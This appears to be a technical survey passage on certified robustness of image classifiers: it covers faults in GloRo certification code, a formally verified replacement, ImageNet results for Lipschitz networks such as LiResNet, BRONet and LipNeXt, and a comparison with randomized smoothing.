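In bfloat16, η can be large enough to affect certification. Scores between 2 and 4 are rounded to multiples of 1/64, so rounding two final scores can shift their difference by 0.016. With perpendicular class vectors of length 1 and K_below = 1, certification at 36/255 needs a margin of only 0.20. Computing the last layer in 32 bits removes this error but not the errors from earlier layers.

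### Three faults in the GloRo code, and a verified replacement

Tobler and colleagues examined the published code of Leino and colleagues and found three ways to obtain false certificates.

The first is in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling it. When a layer has very small weights, that constant outweighs the true length, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm falls. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. At a radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images, out of 10,000 test images. The error in the largest SLL network also came from a small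 constant added to a denominator.

The second fault is in how the code compares scores to build the ⊥ score. It should leave out only the predicted class, but it left out every class tied for the highest score. When all scores were equal, no class remained to compare against, so the code certified the image at any radius, although its true margin was zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

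The third fault is underflow. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz bound becomes exactly zero, and the code certifies every input.

Two simple tests would have exposed these faults. Halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave every K_ji unchanged, however often one repeats it, until the numbers underflow. An input with two equal top scores should always get a radius of zero. The same tests apply to LiResNet, because MinMax, like ReLU, passes a positive scale factor through unchanged. (Any constants added inside the layers have to be scaled to match.)

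Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a formal specification. The program computes each norm by Gram iteration on exact fractions. To stop the numbers from growing, it rescales the matrix at every step and cuts the entries to 16 decimal places, then adds a bound on the resulting error. It takes square roots with Heron's method, starting above the root and never dropping below it. For √2 the sequence is 2, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.41422. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

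The table gives the results for networks trained with GloRo. The last column compares certified accuracy with the figure from the original code.

| Dataset | Radius | Time to compute the bounds | Certified accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | −0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | −0.22 |

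For these normally trained networks, the verified bounds lower the results by at most 0.22 points, which suggests that the faults inflate results mainly when someone supplies unusual weights or inputs. Once the bounds are computed, certifying each image takes about 8 milliseconds.

The verified program handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms. A dense Gram matrix for a layer with 150,528 inputs would have 22.7 billion entries, so an ImageNet version would have to exploit the structure of convolutions. Tobler and colleagues think this may be possible. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding in the forward pass.

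### An attack that must never beat the certificate

An attack tests the whole pipeline. For each certified image, whether or not the model classifies it correctly, the auditor searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction, looking within that image's radius r(x) and not only within 36/255. The search should not round pixels to 256 brightness levels or keep them between 0 and 1, because the certificate covers every real-valued input in the ball. If the search finds even one such perturbation, and its length computed in high precision is within r(x), something in the pipeline is wrong.

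The test finds gross errors, such as the 8,682 false certificates on MNIST, but it can miss moderate ones. If the true slope near an image is 70% of the computed bound, an error could lower that bound by 30% and it would still be valid there. A more sensitive test searches the whole input space for two inputs between which the margin changes faster than K_ji allows. Such a pair disproves the bound even if no test image is nearby. Running the same search on one layer at a time is more sensitive still, because it removes the slack between layers. Power iteration is the right tool for this, since each of its estimates is a lower limit on the layer's true norm, and a claimed norm below any estimate must be wrong.

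Tobler and colleagues ran several standard attacks on their MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. The attacks failed to change the prediction for 97.46% of the test images, and the verified program certified 95.74%. The two figures are consistent, and at most 1.72% of the images are robust but uncertified.

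## Which choices raised certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.0% in 2023 to 41.2% in 2026 at a radius of 36/255, and from 14.2% to 22.4% at a radius of 1. The 14.2% comes from *Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the LiResNet paper, and the 35.0% comes from the final version. The table lists results from LiResNet to LipNeXt, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent.

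| Network | Weights | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, first version (2023) | 51 million (uncertain) | none | – | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet, final version (2023) | 86 million | none | 45.6 / 35.0 | – |
| LiResNet with CHORD layers (2024) | 98 million | 2 million | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| The same, re-run in 2025 | 98 million | none | 47.3 / 35.3 | – |
| The same, re-run in 2025 | 98 million | 2 million | 50.9 / 38.4 | – |
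| AOC network (2025) | 53 million | none | 42.1 / 26.3 | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | none | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt, 4,096 channels (2026) | 1 billion | none | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 5,792 channels (2026) | 2 billion | none | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Lai and colleagues produced the two re-runs to compare BRONet with its predecessor under the same training settings. Each LipNeXt row combines two networks because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate one for each radius.

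### A weak baseline at radius 1

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list LiResNet with 51 million weights, while the final LiResNet paper gives 86 million. They do not explain the difference. A network with 12 blocks of 512 channels and a neck with 2,048 outputs, the layout of the largest CIFAR model, would have 51.6 million weights on ImageNet, so the lower figure may be the network's size in the first version of the paper. If so, their table combines the smaller network's score at radius 1 with the larger network's score at 36/255, and their measured 5.3 minutes per epoch may apply only to the smaller one. They also list the 2024 network with 83 million weights, which is the size of its CIFAR version. Lai and colleagues report 98 million, which matches a count over the layers of the ImageNet version.

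The loss function is a bigger problem for this baseline. *Scaling in Depth* already calls its loss EMMA, but the printed formula adds the full ε · K_yi to every rival class from the start. This is essentially the fixed-margin loss, which Hu and colleagues later found causes underfitting. The scores at radius 1 are consistent with underfitting, since the network classified only 18.8% of the images correctly and certified three quarters of those. The final version of the paper improved on the first by 1.8 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, although the loss may not be the only thing that changed.

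The final version of the LiResNet paper reports ImageNet results only at radius 36/255, and Lai and colleagues report none beyond 108/255. LipNeXt's 8.2-point lead at radius 1 is therefore over a model from an early draft of the LiResNet paper, with perhaps a fortieth of LipNeXt's weights.

LipNeXt's scaling runs allow a rough estimate of how much of this lead comes from size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 64 million weights reached 22.9% certified accuracy at radius 1, and one with a billion reached 30.0%. If the same ratio held for all 1,000 classes, the smaller network would reach about 16%. About six of the lead's eight points would then come from size, and about two from the other changes, including the loss.

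### Generated images gave the largest measured gain

Hu, Leino and colleagues added dense layers to LiResNet and generated images to its training data at the same time, and certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3.3 points. Re-runs by Lai and colleagues largely separate the effects of the two changes.

| Network | Real images only | With 2 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet without the new dense layers | 35.0% | not reported |
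| LiResNet with the new dense layers | 35.3% | 38.3% (re-run: 38.4%) |

Without generated images, the dense layers and the other changes to the network added 0.3 points of certified accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy. The generated images then added 3.1 points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR, the dense layers helped much more when the network also trained on generated images, and the same may be true on ImageNet. Testing this would require training the original LiResNet with generated images. The first two rows also come from different research groups with slightly different training settings, so a difference of 0.3 points is too small to interpret.

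Lai and colleagues trained three networks both with and without generated images, and the images raised certified accuracy by nearly the same amount in each. The table shows each network's certified accuracy without generated images, then with them.

| Network | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with dense layers | 35.3% → 38.4% | 16.9% → 18.9% |
| The same, with logit annealing | 36.6% → 39.4% | 18.7% → 20.6% |
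| BRONet, with logit annealing | 37.6% → 40.7% | 19.6% → 21.6% |

Generated images raised certified accuracy by 2.8 to 3.1 points at the smaller radius and by 1.9 to 2.0 points at the larger one. The gains were similar across losses and layers, which makes this the best-supported result on ImageNet. Clean accuracy also rose by 3.0 to 3.6 points, so the networks did not trade accuracy for robustness.

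### BRONet's other changes

BRONet trained with generated images reached a certified accuracy 5.4 points higher than the 2024 network trained without them. Generated images account for 3.1 of these points. Lai and colleagues measured the effects of the other changes one after another, using only real images.

| Step | Gain at 36/255 | Gain at 72/255 | Gain at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit annealing loss | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
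| ℓ2-norm pooling instead of a learned convolution | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BRO layers | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The order of the steps could affect these figures, because a change may add less once another is in place. Two checks suggest the effect is small. Pooling and BRO layers together add 1.1 points at 36/255 without logit annealing and 1.0 with it. Logit annealing adds 1.3 points when LiResNet trains only on real images and 1.0 when it also trains on generated ones.

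BRONet has 14 convolutional layers on ImageNet, while the LiResNet design has 12 blocks. Lai and colleagues do not say at which step they added the extra layers, so the half-point gain at 36/255 from replacing penalized layers with BRO layers could be partly due to depth.

### LipNeXt changed almost everything at once

At a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt had certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when both were trained only on real images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson describe their lead over earlier work at this radius as 3%. The lead over the best earlier result, from BRONet trained with generated images, is 0.5 points, or 250 of the 50,000 validation images. Neither group reports how much these scores vary between training runs.

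LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights as BRONet, and the two also differ in optimizer, spatial mixing, activation, final layers and loss. No ImageNet run isolates the effect of any of these differences.

LipNeXt was also trained for a smaller radius than BRONet, and a smaller training radius usually favours clean accuracy. The scores fit this pattern, with LipNeXt leading the BRONet trained with generated images by 4.7 points on clean accuracy but only 0.5 on certified accuracy. LipNeXt classifies 15.8% of the images correctly without certifying them, compared with 11.6% for BRONet. A LipNeXt trained for the larger radius might have lower clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson did not vary this setting.

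On the small datasets, a LipNeXt with 64 million weights had higher certified accuracy at radius 36/255 than a BRONet with 68 to 75 million weights, by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Making LipNeXt four times larger added another 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 points, respectively. Both design and size therefore matter on these datasets, and design made the most difference on Tiny-ImageNet, which has the most classes.

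A larger network does not always certify more images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the largest SLL network has 1.1 billion weights and certifies 23.2% of images, while LipNeXt has 64 million weights and certifies 32.0%.

On ImageNet, using a larger network and adding generated training images give about the same certified accuracy for about the same training time. Adding one generated image for each real one roughly doubles BRONet's time per epoch from 10.5 minutes to 21, while LipNeXt, with two billion weights, takes 17.8 minutes on real images alone. Generating BRONet's 2 million extra images takes additional time, although other networks can reuse them.

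Hu, Hu and Fredrikson did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet. Generated images raised the certified accuracy of its 256-million-weight version by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points on CIFAR-100. Training on them is the most obvious next experiment for ImageNet, where LipNeXt would reach about 44% if it gained the same three points as the smaller networks.

### Do the gains from scale keep coming?

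Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that LipNeXt keeps improving as the network gets larger. They tested this on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, because the full dataset would have taken too much computation. In the first series, they varied only the width of a 32-block network.

| Channels | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
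| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | – |
| 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 1.6 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 1.7 |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 1.8 |

Each row doubles the number of weights, and each doubling adds 1.6 to 2.0 points. The gains show no sign of shrinking over a sixteenfold increase in size, so the claim holds for width in this range.

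A second series kept the width at 2,048 channels and varied the depth. A third kept the number of weights at a billion and varied both width and depth. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Blocks | Width fixed at 2,048 channels | Weights fixed at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 | 49.5 / 28.6 |
| 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 | 50.4 / 29.2 |
| 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 51.7 / 30.0 |
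| 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 | 51.2 / 29.6 |
| 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 | 50.1 / 28.9 |

With the width fixed, the first three doublings of depth raise certified accuracy by 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7 points, and the fourth lowers it by 0.1, so depth stops helping at about 64 blocks. Among networks with a billion weights, the one with 32 blocks scores highest, but all five combinations of depth and width score within 1.4 points of each other.

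The last row contains a contradiction. A network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels has a billion weights, so both cells describe the same network, yet one gives 26.8% certified accuracy and the other 28.9%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not comment on this. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 to 128 blocks adds 2.0 points, and depth has not saturated at all. If the lower one is right, a very deep network uses a billion weights much less well than the third series suggests. The two runs may also have used different settings, in which case a gap of 2.1 points between them is larger than any difference in the third series. The preference for 32 blocks over 64, which rests on 0.4 points, is then unreliable. (The clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight blocks also looks out of place. A value of 40.7% would fit the rest of the column, so it may be a misprint.)

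On all 1,000 classes, the only doubling to examine is from one to two billion weights. It added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255. The gain at radius 1 is smaller in points than the gains on 400 classes, but in relative terms both are about 6%. The gains therefore continue at two billion weights, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson claim.

At 1.3 points per doubling of the weights, raising certified accuracy at radius 1 by another ten points would take nearly eight doublings, to more than 400 billion weights. Certified accuracy also depends on the number of classes. The same network with 32 blocks and 4,096 channels reached 30.0% on 400 classes and 21.1% on 1,000, a loss as large as the gain from about five doublings.

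### Why robust networks should need more weights

Two theoretical results predict that size should help, for different reasons. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns how smoothly a function can fit noisy data. Suppose n training examples have d input values each, and their labels contain some random noise. If a function with p parameters fits the examples more closely than the noise allows for, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

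Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p).

The theorem assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples of dimension d, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes about n · d parameters.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images with 150,528 values each, so n · d is about 190 billion, some 90 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. This is only an indication of scale, because the constants in the theorem are unknown. Real photographs also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, which would lower the requirement.

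The second result, by Klas Leino in 2023, concerns the certificate. Hu and colleagues summarize it as a need for extra capacity to learn smooth level curves, which connect points with equal margins, around the decision boundary. The certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary only if the margin grows away from the boundary at the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound permits, which requires each level curve to stay at a constant distance from the boundary.

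In a two-dimensional example, one class occupies the quarter of the plane where x and y are both negative. The point (1, 1) is √2 (about 1.41) from that region. The function max(x, y) has the right boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its value at (1, 1) is 1, so the certificate understates the distance by 29%. The level curves of max(x, y) have a sharp corner where they should be round. Adding a third linear piece, as in max(x, y, (x + y)/√2), makes the value at (1, 1) exact and reduces the largest error to under 8%, and using five pieces reduces it to under 2%.

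In three dimensions, the corresponding function max(x, y, z) understates the distance by up to 42%, and rounding off the corner takes many more pieces. Networks with MinMax or absolute-value activations consist of linear pieces, so they must use some of their weights to approximate curves. The ℓ2-norm pooling in BRONet and LipNeXt avoids this because the level curves of the ℓ2 norm are already round. The pooling gave BRONet a small gain, though that may have had another cause.

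The results are in the direction that both predictions imply. Wider networks certified more images at every step and also gained clean accuracy, as one would expect if smaller networks were too limited to fit the data smoothly. The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the first theorem. If its bound limited these networks, doubling p would allow the Lipschitz constant to fall by a factor of √2 and every certified radius to grow by 41%. BRONet's certified accuracy drops by about ten points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255. On a curve with that slope, the 0.9 points that LipNeXt gained from its last doubling correspond to radii only about 9% larger.

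The theorem gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and training may not come close to it. It is also about how well a network fits its training images, and these papers do not report training accuracy on ImageNet. The steady gains could equally come from the general benefit of size, which also improves networks with no robustness requirement.

Capacity cannot be the only limit. BRONet, with 86 million weights, gained about as much from 2 million extra generated images as LipNeXt gained over BRONet with 23 times the weights. In the theorem, more examples make a smooth fit harder. The generated images must therefore help either because the network classifies new images better or because the generated images are easy, as Hu, Leino and colleagues argue.

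### How far the labels limit the score

Hu and colleagues don't estimate how much mislabelled images and photographs of several objects lower accuracy on ImageNet. A mislabelled validation image counts as certified only if the network predicts the same wrong label, which limits both clean and certified accuracy. This limit is far above current scores, though, since ordinary classifiers get more than 80% of the same labels right and the best network in the table gets 57.0%.

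Photographs with several objects probably lower certified accuracy more than clean accuracy. Suppose a picture of a dog and a tennis ball is labeled "dog." For clean accuracy, a network is correct if it predicts "dog" by even a tiny margin. If the class vectors are perpendicular with length 1 and the layers below have a Lipschitz bound of 1, a certificate requires a margin of 0.20 at a radius of 36/255 and 1.41 at a radius of 1. To reach the larger margin, the network would have to suppress its evidence for the ball.

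The two-billion-weight LipNeXt certifies 72% of its correct predictions at radius 36/255 and 55% at radius 1. The drop is consistent with this account, but it is weak evidence about the labels because certified accuracy falls with the radius on any dataset, even one with perfect labels.

Distances between images do not seem to limit certified accuracy by themselves. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found 100% certified accuracy possible in principle on many standard datasets, because images with different labels lie far enough apart. Such a classifier would need a separate region around each mislabelled image. In a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, every such region also reduces the margins of correctly labelled images nearby. Label noise is therefore relevant to the capacity argument, since Bubeck and Sellke's bound applies to functions that fit the noise.

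Generated images might help partly because their labels are cleaner, since the diffusion model creates each image to show a given class. Training on real images with corrected labels would test this directly. Researchers could also score the existing networks on corrected validation labels without retraining them, or report robust top-k accuracy, which allows both the dog and the ball to be among a network's top predictions.

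## Comparison with randomized smoothing at equal radii

The best Lipschitz network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet's validation images at a radius of 1. Randomized smoothing certifies considerably more at that radius, but it takes far more computation and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

### How a vote over noisy copies becomes a radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and builds a new one. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier picks most often when random Gaussian noise is added to every colour value of the image. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is on the same 0–1 scale as the pixels. Nobody can compute the exact vote of a deep network over all possible noise, so a program estimates it from samples. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention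 Stochasticity*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote. The chance that the true share is below p is at most 0.1%.
4. Abstain if p is one half or less. Otherwise, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

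Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 because 97.7% of a normal distribution lies below the point two standard deviations above its mean. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote "tabby cat", p is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29. With σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.145, so this image counts as certified at a radius of 1.

The radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) comes from a theorem that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. Here p is the share of noisy copies of an image that the base classifier labels, say, "tabby cat". When an attacker moves the image, the noisy copies move with it. The share falls fastest if the classifier answers "tabby cat" only on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards that boundary. The boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and the share drops to one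 half when the image reaches it. If the "tabby cat" region has any other shape, the attacker has to move the image at least as far to bring the share down to one half.

The same argument shows that smoothing is a way to build Lipschitz functions. Give each class i the score s_i = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_i), where p_i is its exact share of the vote. Moving the image by a distance d changes each score by at most d, so the margin between two classes changes by at most 2d. Dividing the margin by 2 gives

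r = ½ · σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the general form of the 2019 theorem for a top class A and a runner-up B. It is also the margin divided by K_ji, with K_ji = 2. If p_B is set to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). A Lipschitz network gets its limited rate of change from its layers, while smoothing gets it from averaging, so the base classifier can be as steep as it likes.

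The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. On average, the noise shifts each colour value by more than 100 of the 255 grey levels. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues added adversarial training in 2019, and in 2020 put a denoising network in front of a classifier that had not been trained on noisy images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser in 2022.

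### What 100,000 samples can and cannot certify

Sampling limits the radius even when the classifier assigns all n noisy copies to the same class. The lower bound on that class's probability is then p = α^(1/n), where α is the allowed error rate. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81, so no image can get a radius above 3.81σ. This is about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

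Certifying a radius of 1 requires either σ of at least 0.26 or more samples. At σ = 0.25, an image would need about 218,000 unanimous votes. A million samples would raise the largest certifiable radius only to 4.35σ, so smoothing papers reach larger radii by adding more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

At LiResNet's speed of about 50,000 images a minute, smoothing with 100,000 samples takes two minutes per image, and the full validation set would take 69 days. This is why smoothing studies use small test sets. Hu and colleagues list several that test on 500 ImageNet images and one, by Carlini and colleagues, that uses 1,000.

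Checking a single radius chosen in advance takes far less computation. For ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, the lower bound on the top class's probability has to exceed 0.977, and 301 unanimous votes are enough for that. An image whose top class gets 99% of the votes needs roughly 1,200 samples. At the same speed, drawing that many samples for each of the 50,000 validation images would take about 20 hours. The 100,000 samples are mainly useful for measuring large radii and for images close to the threshold.

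Lowering the error rate also takes fewer extra samples than the Lipschitz papers suggest. For a unanimous vote, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, whereas Hu and colleagues say that it grows exponentially as the rate falls. Going from an error rate of one in a thousand to one in a million therefore doubles the number of samples. If the number stays at 100,000, the same change lowers the limit on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and the tabby cat's radius from 1.145 to 1.135.

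### CIFAR-10 at four radii

Hu, Leino and colleagues published the first direct comparison between the two approaches, on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.25 to 1. The table gives their figures for the 2024 network with CHORD layers and for four of the smoothing methods. The "smoothed ensemble" is a 2021 method by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

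| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing (2019) | 75.0 / 61.0 | 75.0 / 43.0 | 65.0 / 32.0 | 66.0 / 22.0 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019), better of two versions | 84.3 / 74.9 | 80.1 / 63.4 | 80.1 / 51.9 | 62.2 / 39.6 |
| Smoothed ensemble (2021) | 81.5 / 70.4 | 72.6 / 60.2 | 71.9 / 50.5 | 56.1 / 39.8 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 91.2 / 79.3 | 91.2 / 65.5 | 87.3 / 48.7 | 81.5 / 35.5 |
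| LiResNet with CHORD layers (2024) | 87.0 / 69.5 | 74.3 / 52.2 | 70.0 / 41.7 | 68.1 / 35.1 |

The Lipschitz network has higher certified accuracy than plain smoothing at every radius, with a 13.1-point lead at radius 1. The best smoothing method beats the Lipschitz network by 9.8 points at radius 0.25, 13.3 at 0.5, 10.2 at 0.75 and 4.7 at 1. At radius 1, the diffusion method is only 0.4 points ahead of the Lipschitz network, although its clean accuracy is 13.4 points higher.

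Each row combines results from more than one classifier. A Lipschitz network has the same clean accuracy at every radius, so the four different values in the last row come from four different networks. Clean accuracy also varies within the smoothing rows because smoothing papers usually report the best σ for each radius.

LipNeXt is newer and stronger than the CHORD network, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report its CIFAR-10 results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, radii that the smoothing papers rarely use. Results at the two sets of radii can still be compared because a model's certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. A model's certified accuracy at 0.25 is therefore a lower bound on its certified accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.141), and its clean accuracy is an upper bound.

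On CIFAR-10, the diffusion method certifies between 79.3% and 91.2% at 36/255, and the largest LipNeXt trained with generated images certifies 81.7%. At 72/255 (0.282), the diffusion method certifies between 65.5% and 79.3%, and LipNeXt certifies 68.6%. Either method could be ahead at these two radii. At 108/255 (0.424), the diffusion method certifies at least 65.5% and LipNeXt 55.8%, so smoothing leads by at least 9.7 points.

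### ImageNet at a radius of 1

The LiResNet paper and its two successors list no smoothing scores for ImageNet alongside their own. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing has higher reported certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius. Dhar and colleagues list ImageNet scores for several smoothing methods, but faults in their table affect how to read it.

On ImageNet, their table gives plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 a certified accuracy of 67.1% at radius 0, 48.7% at 0.25, and zero from 0.5 onward. With σ = 0.5, the accuracies are 57.3%, 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and zero from 1 onward. These zeros start too early, since 100,000 samples allow radii up to 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the same table shows accuracies above zero up to 0.75 and 1.5 respectively, as expected.

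The ImageNet rows make sense if the radii are in steps of 0.5. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would then have nonzero scores at 0 and 0.5 and zero from 1 on, and smoothing with σ = 0.5 would have nonzero scores at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and zero at 2. Both rows match this pattern exactly, so the radii are almost certainly on the wrong scale. With steps of 0.5, plain smoothing certifies 36.8% of ImageNet at a radius of 1. The table below uses these steps and gives the range of certified accuracy that monotonicity allows at 36/255.

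| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights, trained for 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% to 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Plain smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 67.1% | 48.7% to 67.1% | 0% |
| Plain smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 57.3% | 45.9% to 57.3% | 36.8% (inferred) |

At a radius of 1, plain smoothing leads LipNeXt by 14.4 points in certified accuracy. At 36/255 (about 0.141) it leads by at least 7.5 points. Smoothing's 48.7% is a lower bound at that radius whether it was reported for 0.25 or 0.5, since both are larger. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 and the LipNeXt trained for 36/255 both classify about 57% of clean images correctly, but smoothing certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.141.

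Plain smoothing is the oldest and weakest of these methods, so the best smoothing result probably leads LipNeXt by more. The main results table of Dhar and colleagues omits diffusion denoising, which gained 13.5 points over plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1. A similar gain on ImageNet would put smoothing about 28 points ahead of LipNeXt.

The same table lists newer methods at a radius of 1. Dual smoothing, which adds noise to two halves of the image's values separately, has 38.4%. Adaptive smoothing, which spreads the noise over several steps, has 39.1%, and the hybrid that Dhar and colleagues propose has 41.1%. Other entries in the table make these figures hard to trust. Incremental smoothing is listed at 10.8% for a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.25. Certifying that radius, which is six times σ, would take about seven billion unanimous votes per image under the usual formula. The table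 also lists two deterministic methods, LOT and SLL, at 37% to 39% for a radius of 1, far above the 22.4% of a LipNeXt with two billion weights.

### Why the comparison is uneven

Smoothing can use outside data more easily because, as Brau and colleagues point out, it treats the base classifier as a black box, so the network can be pretrained on any number of other images. The LipNeXt models in the table were trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson leave training on large collections of images and captions to future work. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in data, though plain smoothing as Cohen and colleagues defined it needs no pretraining and still leads.

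Choosing the best σ or training a separate Lipschitz network for each radius overstates a method's performance, because a deployed system has to fix σ or the network in advance. Neither choice changes the ranking on ImageNet. Plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of at least 45.9% at radius 36/255 and 36.8% at radius 1, so one smoothed classifier beats two LipNeXt networks, each at the radius it was trained for.

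Small test sets make scores noisier but do not favour either side. A score of 36.8% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 points on 500 images and about 3.0 on 1,000. For LipNeXt, tested on all 50,000 validation images, the margin is about 0.4. A 14-point lead is well outside these margins, but differences of two or three points between smoothing methods are not.

Other differences work against smoothing. An abstention counts as a failure, even if the smoothed classifier would have been right. The lower bound also reduces every radius, though only slightly with tens of thousands of samples. For an image with exactly 99% of the vote, the exact radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.163, but the procedure certifies about 1.145.

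Smoothing may issue some false certificates. At an error rate of 0.1% per image, the expected number is at most 50 over the whole validation set and at most one over 1,000 images. These errors cannot explain smoothing's 14-point lead, which is more than 7,000 of the 50,000 images.

Researchers who use randomized smoothing could remove one of these difficulties without running the classifier again. Smoothing computes a radius for every image, so anyone with a list of those radii could count how many reach 36/255.

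### A proof against a probability

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson argue that smoothing is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, even if its false-certificate rate is below 0.1%. The arithmetic above weakens this argument, because lowering the rate to one in a million shrinks the tabby cat's radius by less than 1%. The expected number of false certificates over 50,000 images would then be at most 0.05. A Lipschitz certificate can also fail, for example because of an unconverged norm or a rounding error, and it comes with no stated probability of failure.

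A stronger objection to randomized smoothing is that its certificate applies to the exact vote over all possible noise, which nobody can compute, while a deployed system uses a finite sample. Suppose an attacker moves an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, so that the correct class has 50.1% of the exact vote and one rival has the rest. A fresh sample of 100,000 votes then puts the rival ahead about 26% of the time. A system that follows the abstention rule will nearly always refuse to answer, so an attacker inside the certified radius can force a refusal, but hardly ever a wrong answer.

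A Lipschitz network gives the same label everywhere in the certified ball, and anyone can check this with one forward pass. But if the network refuses every image it cannot certify at the chosen radius, it can, like randomized smoothing, refuse a perturbed image inside the ball, because an image near the edge has almost no certified radius left.

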